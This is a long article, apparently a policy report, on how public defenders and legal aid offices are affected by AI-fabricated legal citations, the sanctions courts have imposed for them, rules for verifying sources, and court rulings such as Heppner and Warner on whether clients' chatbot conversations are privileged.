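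| Turner | 8 August | To use evidence the defence called illegally obtained | Invented quotations from four cases | The trial judge |
| McGrath | 13 August, amended 13 November | To block treatment in place of prosecution | Only one of 12 authorities was real and accurately cited throughout | Defence lawyers |
| Kjoller | 4 September | To keep him in jail before trial | Three nonexistent cases | Defence lawyers |
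| Mosley | 11 September, amended 13 November | To block treatment in place of prosecution | Nearly the same as in McGrath | Defence lawyers |

On 28 August, the judge in the Turner case warned Lydia Stuart, the office's second-in-command, about AI hallucinations. Stuart says the office immediately told its staff not to rely on AI in their legal work. One week later, the office filed the answer in Kjoller's case.

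Madison Maxwell, the prosecutor who wrote five of the six briefs, denied for months that she had used AI. She told defence lawyers that she had mixed up citations from cases open in different browser tabs, and told a judge that she had put quotation marks around words she meant to italicise. Stuart told Thomas Angell, the acting public defender, that an unfounded motion for sanctions could lead to sanctions. He took this as a threat, but she says she was only stating a general principle. The prosecutors' office filed amended briefs in November that still contained errors, which it did not fully correct until January 2026.

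The appeals court twice refused to impose sanctions. In January 2026 the California Supreme Court sent the matter back and, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, ordered the appeals court to make the district attorney show why his office should not be sanctioned. The office conceded in February that its brief in Kjoller's case had "all the markings" of AI errors. Government Technology's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors* reports that the office had taken one prosecutor off all casework and started using an AI program from a legal research company.

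Maxwell, who resigned in May, gave a different account in a sworn declaration in August. She said that Stuart had urged prosecutors to use AI without any policy or training, and had refused to let her report the mistakes immediately. She said she had used AI to edit documents without knowing that it could insert nonexistent cases. She still could not tell which errors came from AI, which from her own drafting and which from the effects of illness. When CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation, asked about the declaration, the office did not immediately respond.

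Days later, CalMatters reported that the appeals court had appointed a judge to investigate. Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* says only that the court announced its intention to appoint a referee to take evidence and make findings. The court does not appear to have published any findings or imposed a sanction since then.

Public defenders were essential to finding the errors but could easily have missed them. Their office handles most of the county's criminal cases with less than half the district attorney's budget, according to a court filing quoted in Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief*. It cannot check every citation in every prosecution brief. Angell asked the appeals court for $23,000 in fees for the time spent uncovering the errors, ABA Journal reported. When the other side uses AI carelessly,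 a defender's workload goes up even if the defender's own office uses no AI.

The appeals court agreed that Kjoller's detention was unlawful and ordered a new bail hearing, so the prosecution lost that argument despite citing invented cases. He was later convicted at trial on firearms charges, and public accounts do not connect that verdict to the false citations. It is still unknown whether the errors harmed the other three defendants.

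### A homeless client in Haringey

Frederick Ayinde lost his London home in May 2023. He had kidney disease and high blood pressure, and several doctors told the London Borough of Haringey that homelessness put him in serious danger. The council decided he was not a priority for housing. He slept on park benches and friends' sofas, and in July 2024 he had a heart attack. A county court overturned the decision that August, but the council still did not house him.

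Haringey Law Centre, a charity, then brought a judicial review, in which the High Court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. Legal aid paid for the case. The law centre hired Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, to write the legal argument. She cited five cases that do not exist. She also wrote that the law required the council to house Ayinde while it reviewed his case, although the statute says only that it "may" do so.

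Nobody raised the false citations for more than five months. A deputy High Court judge allowed the case to go ahead in October 2024 and ordered the council to house Ayinde in the meantime. The council had not filed a defence. In February 2025 one of its lawyers looked up the cases, could not find five of them and asked the law centre for copies. The law centre asked Forey, who drafted a reply that called the problems "cosmetic errors". A paralegal sent it after changing "I" to "we" and "me" to "we", on a supervising solicitor's instructions.

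Ritchie (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, thought the argument about Ayinde's medical needs was good and asked, "Why put a fake case in?" The judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's wasted legal costs, and cut the amount the council had to pay Ayinde's lawyers from £13,500 to £6,500. The law centre's fees made up £5,000 of that cut, so the charity lost £7,000 in total.

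The matter went to two senior judges, who ruled on 6 June 2025. Sharp and Johnson (2025), in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, did not find that Forey had used AI. She denied using it for research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The judges thought she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. They decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision, but referred her to the barristers' regulator.

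The ruling imposes duties on two groups:

- Lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments, before they advise a client or go to court. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research.
- People who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone providing legal services there understands and meets these duties. In future cases of this kind, the court will ask whether they have done so.

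Sharp and Johnson add that guidance alone has not worked and that public criticism will rarely be enough. Courts can also make costs orders, throw out a case, refer a lawyer to a regulator, begin contempt proceedings, which can lead to up to two years in prison, or, in the worst cases, involve the police.

The law centre explained that it had little public funding and a heavy caseload, relied on specialist barristers and did not check their citations. Many legal aid offices would find this familiar. The judges accepted that the centre was overstretched but thought this made professional standards more important. They cleared the paralegal and referred the supervising solicitor to the solicitors' regulator because he had responded inadequately to the council's warning. The law centre now checks every citation from every barrister it hires. This is the right rule, but it requires a short-staffed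 charity to repeat work it has already paid for.

The same ruling dealt with a solicitor who had filed research that his client had done partly with AI. Of 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist. A lawyer who files a client's research is responsible for it, and this applies to defenders whose clients bring them legal advice from ChatGPT.

Ayinde himself got the housing he had gone to court for. The council provided it after the October order and was still housing him when Ritchie heard the costs dispute in April 2025.

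### Sanctions on defence lawyers

Courts have also punished criminal defense lawyers, including at least one public defender. Government Technology reports that in 2025 a federal judge in Sacramento fined a public defender $1,500 for a brief that cited nonexistent case law. The lawyer had refused to admit that it was more than a minor error. This is a clear example of the problem in a publicly funded office, but one case can't show how common it is there.

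In *People v. Alvarez*, decided in October 2025, a California appeals court fined a defence lawyer with 54 years in practice and had the State Bar notified (McConnell, 2025). Reason's *Court Especially Concerned About Hallucinations in Criminal Defense Lawyer's Filings* (2025) describes a filing that cited a nonexistent case and included a quotation that was not in the decision cited for it. The lawyer said he had modified the quotation "to incorporate broader principles". Here too, it is unclear who paid the lawyer.

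The penalties vary widely. The largest fine in these California cases was $10,000, in the civil appeal *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), where a lawyer's brief had more than 20 invented quotations. In September 2026, a Los Angeles judge fined a lawyer for the insurer State Farm $999.99, one cent below the amount at which state law requires notice to the State Bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

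Sharp and Johnson's approach makes more sense than a fixed scale. The factors they list include whether the lawyer gives an immediate, full and truthful explanation. A defender who finds a false citation should be able to correct it the same day without asking permission from a supervisor who fears bad publicity. If Maxwell's account is right, Nevada County's prosecutors were not free to do this.

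### Counting the incidents

The tracker of fabricated citations that Cheong and colleagues cite is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. Its newest available figures that separate self-represented litigants from lawyers are from April 2026. Of 1,345 incidents, 803 (60%) involved self-represented litigants, 509 (38%) involved lawyers, and 16 involved judges.

The database held 569 cases on 20 November 2025, so the total more than doubled in about five months. This could mean that more people are using AI, that more of them are careless, or that judges and opposing lawyers have started to look for fake citations, and probably all three are true.

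To turn these counts into an error rate, a researcher would need to know not only how many filings people prepared with AI but also what share of the bad ones courts noticed. The calculation would be

error rate = incidents found ÷ (share of errors found × filings prepared with AI).

If lawyers filed 1 million documents prepared with AI and courts found half of the bad ones, the 509 incidents would imply an error rate of about 0.1%. If lawyers filed only 100,000 and courts found one bad filing in 20, the rate would be about 10%. Both sets of assumptions are invented, and we can't determine from the database which is closer to the truth.

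These three episodes show why the share of fake citations that gets found is so uncertain. A judge granted Ayinde temporary housing without anyone raising the fake cases. The opposing lawyer in *Noland* was fooled too, and told the Daily Journal in *State Court of Appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI hallucinations*, "I never thought to check his cites." Maxwell told a judge that she had copied one false citation from another brief, but Civil Rights Corps said in March that the prosecutors had still not identified that brief.

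The database also tracks court decisions about AI hallucinations, so it can miss a false filing that a lawyer quietly withdraws. Someone must decide whether AI produced a false citation, and even the judges in Ayinde's case could not establish that. An incident may involve a single wrong quotation or dozens of fake cases.

For the same reasons, the split between the two groups does not show that self-represented litigants make more mistakes per filing than lawyers. It also gives little information about punishment. CalMatters reported in August 2026 that the database had more than 130 incidents from California, and that judges there had fined 19 lawyers and self-represented litigants since the *Noland* ruling, so most incidents in the state have probably not led to a fine.

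### Why punishing the lawyer may not help the client

A fine usually goes to the court or the opposing side and does not give the client a better brief. A client who has already lost must normally meet the test for ineffective counsel from *Strickland v. Washington*. David Washington had pleaded guilty to three murders in Florida, and his lawyer did little to find evidence that might have persuaded the judge to spare his life. The Supreme Court upheld the death sentence, and Florida executed Washington two months later.

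Judges strongly presume that the lawyer's work was reasonable, because many decisions that look bad afterwards were sensible at the time. Invented testimony should overcome that presumption, since no competent lawyer would file it as a strategy.

The client must also show prejudice, meaning a reasonable probability that better work would have changed the result. That probability must be high enough to undermine confidence in the outcome, but it need not exceed 50 percent. If the poor work was on an appeal, the client must show a reasonable probability that a competent brief would have won.

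If nobody had noticed the invented witnesses in Sandoval's brief and he had lost, his next lawyer could easily have shown that the brief was unacceptable, but would also have had to find a real argument in the trial record with a reasonable chance of success. Without one, the conviction would have stood. Courts presume prejudice in a few situations, such as when a defendant has no lawyer at all at a critical stage, but they would probably have applied the ordinary test here because the lawyer did file a brief.

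Omissions would be even harder to detect, because a client may never learn that an AI summary left out a witness who supported the alibi. An office should therefore keep the original material, the instructions it gave the AI and the output. In Ayinde's case, Forey deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice after the hearing before Ritchie, so the next court could not trace where the fake cases came from.

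*Strickland* also applies only where the Constitution guarantees a lawyer. That includes a criminal trial and a first appeal as of right, but generally not later optional appeals or most civil cases. An American tenant who loses a home because of a legal aid lawyer's AI error may be able to sue for malpractice, but any damages may come too late to save the home.

None of the clients in the three episodes has had to pass the test. Kjoller's false citations came from the prosecution, Ayinde's case was civil and in England, and Sandoval got a new lawyer before the court decided his appeal. The court's handling of Sandoval's appeal is the best model for a criminal case. When a court finds an AI error in time, it should replace the lawyer if necessary and allow a new brief and time to write it.

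Throwing out the filing is much more dangerous for the client. In June 2026 the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a petition because of fabricated AI citations, as OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) reported. If a court did that to a prisoner, the prisoner would lose the appeal because of the lawyer's mistake.

### Disclosure, certification and source checking

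Cheong and colleagues note that American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI in court filings, some of which ban it altogether. Most of the debate concerns three milder rules. A disclosure rule requires filers to say that they used AI, a certification rule requires them to sign a statement that someone has checked the filing, and a source-checking rule requires lawyers to open and read the original sources. Some orders, including the one in Miami-Dade and Broward, combine these rules. One judge in New Mexico requires disclosure at the top of the document and certification that the text is accurate, according to a blog post by the legal software company Kaizen.

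The table shows how each rule would probably have worked in the three episodes.

| Error | Disclosure | Certification | Source checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented witnesses, New Mexico | Might have made the court suspicious sooner | Doubtful, because Aarons trusted the summary | Yes, if he compared it with the trial record |
| Nonexistent cases, Nevada County | Unlikely, because the prosecutor denied using AI | No, because she had already sworn to one of the briefs | Yes, in minutes |
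| Real cases that did not support the argument, Nevada County | Unlikely, for the same reason | Unlikely | Yes, if she read the cases |
| Nonexistent cases, Haringey | Unlikely, because the barrister denied using AI | Unlikely, because she had already signed the argument | Yes, on a free website |
| "Must" instead of "may", Haringey | No | Unlikely | Yes, by reading the statute |

Disclosure could help a public defender's office that cannot check every prosecution brief, because it could start with those marked as AI-assisted. But the rule works only if prosecutors are honest and agree on what counts as AI. One lawyer in the Princeton interviews called such orders "vague and unenforceable", because they might even cover spelling correction. Maxwell's declaration shows the difficulty, since a prosecutor who thought she was only using AI to edit might not have disclosed it. And if nearly every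 filing eventually carries the same notice, the notice will no longer help defenders choose which briefs to check first.

Certification is useful when several people work on a brief because it makes clear who is responsible. Government Technology describes a federal case in New Mexico in which an out-of-state lawyer wrote a brief with six fake cases and the local lawyer filed it without reading it. Having to sign a personal statement might have made the local lawyer read the brief. But Maxwell had verified the answer in Kjoller's case under penalty of perjury, and it still contained errors. A busy lawyer can sign a certification without checking the filing.

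Of the three rules, only source checking would have caught all the errors in the table. The California Court of Appeal (2025) set a strict version in *Noland*, under which no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified", whether it came from AI or anywhere else. Covering every source avoids any argument about whether the lawyer used AI. The rule would also cover a citation that a defender copies from a colleague's old brief in a shared library such as New Jersey's.

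How much of this work a lawyer can delegate is an important question for an overloaded office. The headline of Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) sums up one answer, and *Noland* points the same way. A paralegal or a program can still do the first steps and leave the lawyer those that need legal judgement:

1. Confirm that the case exists and that its name matches its number. The number Forey gave for one invented housing case belongs to a real decision about a charity's business rates, so a program that checked only the number would have passed it.
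2. Search the decision for every quotation.
3. Read enough of the decision to see whether it supports the argument. The amended briefs in Nevada County replaced some fake citations with real cases that still did not support the point.
4. Check that no later court has overruled it.
5. Compare every statement about the evidence with the transcript or exhibit, and go back to the recording if a computer made the transcript.

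A legal database can help with the first four steps but not the fifth, which would have saved Sandoval's brief. If the statement of facts in a murder appeal cites the record 100 times and each check takes two minutes, the lawyer needs about three hours and 20 minutes to check them all. That is reasonable when a life sentence is at stake, and an office that cannot spare the time should not use an AI summary in the brief.

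## United States v. Heppner: when prosecutors can read a client's AI conversations

What an AI assistant writes can harm a client, as it did in Sandoval's appeal. A client can also be harmed by typing in the facts of the case, because the company that runs the assistant may keep them and a prosecutor may obtain them.

In November 2025, FBI agents searched the Dallas home of Bradley Heppner, a financial executive whom a grand jury had charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. They seized papers and devices, including about 31 documents that recorded Heppner's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, about his defence. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection kept the documents from prosecutors. Rakoff, who sits in the federal trial court in Manhattan, knew of no earlier American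 decision on the question.

Heppner, who was not a public defender's client, spent $59 million on his house, according to *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Kelly, 2026). But Rakoff's reasoning doesn't depend on a defendant's wealth, and people who get little time with an overworked lawyer have more reason than Heppner did to ask a chatbot for help.

### What each protection covers

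Attorney-client privilege keeps certain conversations out of evidence. In New York's federal courts, a person who claims it must show that the communication was:

1. between a client and a lawyer;
2. meant to be confidential, and in fact kept confidential;
3. for the purpose of getting or giving legal advice.

If a client tells a lawyer "I drove the car", the prosecutor cannot make either of them repeat it. The privilege does not cover the fact itself, so the prosecutor can still use camera footage to prove that the client was driving.

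Work-product protection covers material prepared for a case, such as a lawyer's interview notes or strategy outline, whether or not anyone sends it to the client. In civil cases the other side can sometimes obtain this material by showing a substantial need for it, although a lawyer's own opinions and theories are very hard to get. Sharing work product with an outsider normally doesn't end the protection unless the material goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one, whereas telling an outsider usually ends attorney-client privilege. Courts disagree about whether work-product protection covers what a client prepares alone.

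### Why Rakoff refused both

After he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to produce reports on what he might argue about the facts and the law. His lawyers said that he had included information they had given him, that he wrote the reports to talk to them, and that he later shared the contents with them. They also conceded that they had not told him to use Claude, which seriously weakened their argument for keeping the reports from prosecutors.

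Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of the three tests for privilege, and perhaps all three. He thought Claude's not being a lawyer was enough to defeat the claim. He answered commentators who compare a chatbot to a word processor by noting that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either. In his view, the privilege depends on a trusting human relationship with a licensed professional who owes the client duties.

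Rakoff also held that the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. In a footnote, Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in anything privileged from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege by sharing it. The footnote may be the most dangerous part of the ruling for ordinary clients, because a client who pastes a lawyer's letter into a chatbot to have it explained could give prosecutors an argument for reading the letter.

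Rakoff thought the purpose of the conversations was a closer question. Because Heppner had acted on his own initiative, the judge asked whether Heppner had wanted legal advice from Claude, not whether he later discussed the results with his lawyers. Claude disclaims giving legal advice, and did so when prosecutors asked it. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because a disclaimer that reflects what a company is willing to promise doesn't show what the user wanted.

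On work product, Rakoff followed the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Its precedents protect material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel". Heppner's documents later affected his lawyers' strategy but did not reflect it when he wrote them.

Heppner's lawyers relied on Rule 16 of the federal criminal rules, which shields documents "made by the defendant" for the defence. Rakoff replied that the rule limits only what a defendant must hand over in discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence. Agents had seized these documents under a warrant, he noted, and Heppner did not challenge its validity. Rakoff also declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which a magistrate judge of the same court protected material that a party had prepared without a lawyer's direction.

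McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the work-product ruling surprising given the wording of Rule 16. Rakoff's reading has an odd result, because prosecutors could not have demanded the documents from Heppner in discovery, but agents could seize them from his house.

### Translators, email and the privacy policy

Many critics accept that Heppner had no attorney-client privilege. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, point out that he would also have had none if he had searched Google for fraud defences or asked a well-informed friend. They think Rakoff should have relied only on his finding that no lawyer took part in the conversation. He also relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, and they argue that this reasoning threatens privilege for many other things clients do online.

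Email is their most useful comparison. Google and Microsoft have terms similar to Anthropic's, yet lawyers and clients exchange privileged emails through both. In 2024 the Second Circuit held that Google's terms of service did not end a defendant's reasonable expectation that his emails would be private from the government. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 477R also allows lawyers to send client information electronically if they take reasonable steps to protect it.

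The comparison addresses only part of Rakoff's reasoning. Google only carries a client's email to a lawyer, but Heppner's messages went to Claude, which is not a lawyer. They would have failed the first test even if the chatbot had been perfectly confidential.

It works much better for translation. A client who speaks little English may use an AI translator to write to a lawyer or read the lawyer's reply. A human interpreter would not break the privilege, but on Rakoff's reading of the privacy policy, an AI translator might. Curl and Kshirsagar put the price of legal translation at $0.20 to $0.40 a word, so translating a 2,000-word letter would cost $400 to $800. A public defender's office can hire interpreters for meetings, but the client may need to read or write a letter when no interpreter is available.

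In *The First Federal AI Privilege Ruling Gets the Right Result*, Kemp also thinks the result was right but objects that Rakoff relied on the broadest rights in Anthropic's terms without examining which product and training settings Heppner used.

In *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, the law professors Roth and Wexler reject much more of the ruling. They start from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which the Second Circuit extended the privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs. The court asked whether such help was "necessary, or at least highly useful" for the client to consult the lawyer. It saw no difference between a lawyer sending the client to an interpreter and a client bringing one along. Roth and Wexler conclude that a client who uses a chatbot to organise facts for a lawyer should have a chance to meet the same test, even if the lawyer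 never suggested using one.

Roth and Wexler apply this directly to public defence. Clients whose lawyers have hundreds of cases may reasonably think their lawyers cannot do enough research without help. But Roth and Wexler admit that the classic cases concern a lawyer who lacked a skill, such as a foreign language, rather than time. Some courts also require the help to be nearly indispensable. A defendant who asks a chatbot for a second opinion would probably fail to keep the conversation from prosecutors, while one who uses it to translate a statement for the lawyer has a good argument.

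*Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) gives the fullest defence of the ruling. Langan is a career law clerk to a federal judge, and Herrera and Nugent were summer interns in the same chambers. The paper responds to an article by Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that makes AI for courts. McCormack and Klapper argue that Claude is a computing tool that cannot testify or decide to reveal a secret, so using it should not count as telling another person.

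Langan and colleagues reply that a model trained on users' conversations might repeat parts of them to someone else. Researchers have extracted names and phone numbers from an early OpenAI model, and large parts of copyrighted books from several newer models, including a version of Claude. An ordinary email service does not create this risk. But Langan and colleagues concede that the chance of such a leak may be tiny, and the argument does not apply if the company does not train on the user's text.

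Their argument from precedent is stronger. A trial judge must follow the appeals court above, and more than 20 years earlier the Second Circuit had limited work product to material prepared by or for counsel. Roth and Wexler have the better reading of Rule 16, but it may take the Second Circuit itself to adopt it. Judges elsewhere are already free to disagree with Rakoff, and so are other judges in Manhattan, just as he was free to disagree with *Shih*.

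### The same day in Michigan

Rakoff announced his ruling from the bench on 10 February 2026. The same day, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) in Detroit protected the AI material of Sohyon Warner, who was suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer. The defendants had asked for everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit.

| | *Heppner* | *Warner* |
|---|---|---|
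| Case | Federal prosecution in New York | Federal civil lawsuit in Michigan |
| Lawyer | Had lawyers, who did not tell him to use AI | Represented herself |
| How the other side sought the material | Seized it under a search warrant | Asked for it in discovery |
| Work-product rule | Covers what counsel prepares or requests | Covers what a party or its representative prepares |
| Effect of sharing it with an AI company | Waived any privilege | Did not waive work-product protection |

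The civil rule mattered most, because it expressly covers material that a party prepares. Patti also held that a litigant gives up work-product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way likely to get it to one. He called AI programs "tools, not persons". He told the defendants that their preoccupation with Warner's use of AI needed "to abate". They had no evidence that she had uploaded their confidential documents.

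The two rulings are mostly compatible. Rakoff's view of waiver concerned attorney-client privilege, which an outsider's involvement can easily destroy, while Patti relied on work-product protection. But the judges disagree about whether a chatbot is a third party. Rakoff treated Claude as one, to whom Heppner had disclosed his secrets.

In March 2026, a Colorado federal court followed *Warner* in *Morgan v. V2X*. Langan and colleagues report that the court protected a self-represented man's AI-assisted preparation but made him name the tool, so that the defendant could assess the risk to its confidential documents. The court thought the defendant was very unlikely to obtain what he had typed "absent some legal process to compel it". This is reassuring in an employment case, but much less so in a criminal one, because prosecutors can get search warrants.

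### Warrants to the AI company, and Heppner's appeal

Prosecutors can also seek a defendant's AI conversations from the company that provides the assistant. Roth and Wexler describe *United States v. Kim*, another Manhattan prosecution, in which the government used a warrant to seek a defendant's ChatGPT prompts from OpenAI. In June 2026 the defence asked the court to quash the warrant, arguing that the prompts were connected to communications with counsel. It is unclear how the judge ruled.

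Civil courts can also order the release of such records. On 5 December 2026, Owen (2026) reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* that, despite OpenAI's objections, a federal judge in California had ordered the release of conversations belonging to an 18-year-old who killed eight people in British Columbia. Victims and their families are suing the company. The dispute was about secrecy rather than legal advice, but it shows that a company's objections may not keep a conversation private.

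In May 2026, a jury convicted Heppner of fraud, conspiracy and lying to auditors. Kelly reported in October that the court had postponed his sentencing without setting a new date, after he changed lawyers. He reportedly plans to appeal. Defendants normally appeal after sentencing, so the Second Circuit may not consider Rakoff's ruling for a long time. It could also avoid the privilege question by finding that the documents made no difference to the verdict. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a criminal defendant's chatbot conversations are privileged.

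Although the documents were not privileged, Rakoff suggested at the February hearing that it could be problematic for prosecutors to use them at trial, according to Law360's *AI Docs Sent By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says* (2026). But even if prosecutors never show such a document to a jury, they can learn from it what the defence plans to argue.

### A client who asks a chatbot before meeting the lawyer

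Suppose police arrest a man for driving the getaway car in a robbery, and a judge releases him a few days before he is due to meet his public defender. While he waits, he tells a chatbot that he drove his cousin to the shop but knew nothing about a gun, and asks whether he is guilty. The chatbot gives him a fair summary of the law on accomplices. The conversation is now a written record in which he admits driving the car and names his cousin.

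Under Rakoff's approach, this man is in a worse position than Heppner. He had no lawyer, so no lawyer could have told him to use the chatbot, and the conversation could not reveal a lawyer's strategy. The rule against hearsay would not keep the conversation out, because prosecutors may use a defendant's own statements against him. The *Miranda* rules would not help either, since no police officer was questioning him.

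His lawyer would still have several arguments. The man was preparing his own defence, as Warner was preparing her own lawsuit, and a judge outside New York might extend work-product protection to him. If he had been writing an account for his future lawyer, Roth and Wexler's test might protect it. It is uncertain whether a criminal court would accept either argument. Police generally need a warrant to search a phone, so the lawyer could also make the more familiar arguments that the warrant was invalid or did not cover chatbot conversations.

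The better protection is a warning, but a lawyer who gives it at the first meeting may be three days late. A defender's office could put a few sentences on its website, on posters in the courthouse and on the papers that people receive when a judge appoints counsel:

- Do not tell a chatbot what happened, and do not paste in letters from your lawyer.
- If you have already done so, stop, and tell your lawyer at the first meeting.
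- Do not delete anything before you have spoken to your lawyer.

Deleting a conversation during an investigation could lead to a new charge of destroying evidence, and the AI company may still have a copy. The warning should also be in the languages the office's clients speak, because clients who need translation have a particular reason to use AI tools.

Telling clients to avoid chatbots completely would probably fail, and it would deprive some of them of useful help. A client can ask what happens at a first court appearance with little risk, but describing the events, the evidence or the lawyer's advice is dangerous.

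Pen and paper are safer than an AI assistant for a client preparing an account for a lawyer. Rakoff distinguished Heppner's documents from confidential notes that a client writes for a lawyer, citing *United States v. DeFonte* (2006). In that case, the Second Circuit said the privilege would seem to cover an outline of what a client wants to discuss with a lawyer and later does discuss. Curl and Kshirsagar doubt that the privilege would have protected Heppner's reports even on a legal pad, if agents had seized it before he gave it to his lawyers. Under *DeFonte*, a client still seems to have a fair chance of protecting such notes, especially if they are plainly meant for the lawyer and the two then discuss them.

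### Files that never leave the computer

Lawyers and clients can put confidential material at risk without uploading it to an AI tool. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, which a federal magistrate judge in Kansas decided on 2 December 2026, Alan Tillman was defending a trademark lawsuit without a lawyer. He kept Airbnb's confidential files on his own hard drive and gave Codex, an OpenAI agent that can open files and carry out tasks on a computer, access to the folder.

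The court's protective order limited what each side could do with the other's confidential documents. Anyone who intended to submit them to an AI tool first had to certify in writing that they could delete the documents from the tool, that unauthorised people could not see them, and that the tool was secure. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Judge Jennifer Wieland found that giving the AI agent access to the documents was submitting them. Tillman conceded that the agent had reviewed an expert's report.

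The ruling fits how these tools usually work. The original file stays on the hard drive, but the agent reads it and sends some of its text to a language model, which normally runs on the company's servers. If a defender gives an agent a whole case folder to tidy up the file names, the agent may also read the witness statements.

Wieland barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, ordered him to move it where his AI tools couldn't access it, and made him pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for the sanctions motion. But she refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike his AI-assisted filings. Either side can still object to the district judge. The decision interprets one clause in one civil case, so a court might read an order that forbids only "uploading" differently.

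Tillman said he could erase his own folder but could not certify what happened in the provider's backups. A defender with a standard business subscription may have the same problem, and should find out from the seller what happens to deleted data in backups before certifying its deletion.

AI clauses are becoming common. In *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, Bush (2026) counted at least five federal district courts that had issued or analysed them by early 2026. Some are very broad. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, another Kansas civil case, a judge restricted the use of publicly accessible AI tools even for evidence that was not otherwise confidential. The judge rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the restriction would raise their costs, according to eDiscovery Today's *Access to Open AI Tools for Reviewing Discovery Materials Denied by Court* (2026).

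A public defender has more reason than a company to resist a clause like that, because the lost hours would otherwise go to other clients' cases. The defender should ask for wording that defines access as well as uploading and requires only promises the seller has confirmed it can keep.

### What the lawyer can rely on

*Heppner* did not decide whether a lawyer's own use of AI is protected. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, lists this among the questions Rakoff left open, along with non-public tools, other companies' privacy policies and use that a lawyer directs. Several common precautions are therefore based on older law or on predictions.

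| Precaution | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Client keeps the case out of public chatbots | A ruling, *Heppner*, though it does not bind other judges |
| Self-represented civil litigant claims work-product protection for AI material | Rulings in *Warner* and *Morgan* |
| Office keeps AI agents out of folders covered by a protective order | A ruling, *Tillman*, on one clause |
| Lawyer uses a secure tool to prepare a case | Established work-product law, but neither *Heppner* nor *Warner* tested a lawyer's use |
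| Client uses AI on the lawyer's instructions | A prediction from one remark by Rakoff |
| Contract forbids training and limits retention | Ethics guidance, and a prediction from Rakoff's reasoning |
| Client consents to the lawyer's use of AI | Ethics guidance, not a ruling on privilege |

*Counsel's direction.* Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a professional who acts as a lawyer's agent. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* treats this as an invitation to defence lawyers. The remark is tentative, since Rakoff did not have to decide the point and would still have had to find the conversation confidential. A lawyer who wants to rely on this argument should record in advance which tool the client will use, for what task, and why the lawyer needs the result. The client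 should work in the office's account, not a personal one. A sentence in every engagement letter telling clients that they may use AI would look like an attempt to create privilege by wording alone.

The law is more favourable to a lawyer's own research. A defender who asks an assistant to compare two witness statements is preparing a case, which is what work-product protection is for. Roth and Wexler cite decisions that treat a lawyer's research for a client as privileged, even though searches in a commercial database reveal something to its owner. The risk is greater if the lawyer types a client's confidences into a free chatbot, because a prosecutor could then quote Rakoff's footnote on waiver. McGuireWoods expects public AI companies' disclaimers to endanger the privilege for lawyers too, but considers work-product protection more robust.

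An AI company's promise not to train on an office's data keeps that data out of future models, but the company may still store every prompt for weeks or months, and the government can obtain those prompts with a warrant. Del Pizzo and Singh (2026), in *Federal Court Rejects Privilege Assertion for AI-Generated Research*, advise lawyers to use only tools whose contracts guarantee confidentiality, prohibit training on what users enter, limit retention and meet good security standards. Langan and colleagues note that Anthropic does not train on data from its commercial products by default, unlike data from the free version that Heppner apparently used. An office should get the promise not to train in its contract rather than depend on a default that could change.

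The contract should also state how long the company keeps backups, which employees and subcontractors can read prompts, and what the company does with conversations that its safety systems flag. These terms don't make up for the absence of a lawyer when a client talks to an AI alone. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that Rakoff's reasoning also applies to some business-grade tools, if they let nonlawyers ask legal questions on their own.

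*Warrants and subpoenas to the seller.* Privilege survives a subpoena to the company that sells the AI tool, but someone has to assert it before the company hands over the data. The office therefore needs the seller to promise immediate notice of any demand, so that it can ask a judge to block or narrow it. But a court can order the seller to keep some demands secret, so storing less data is more dependable. If the seller deletes prompts within a day, an investigator can collect little, and if the model runs on the office's own equipment or, as in New Jersey, on state servers, no outside AI company has the prompts.

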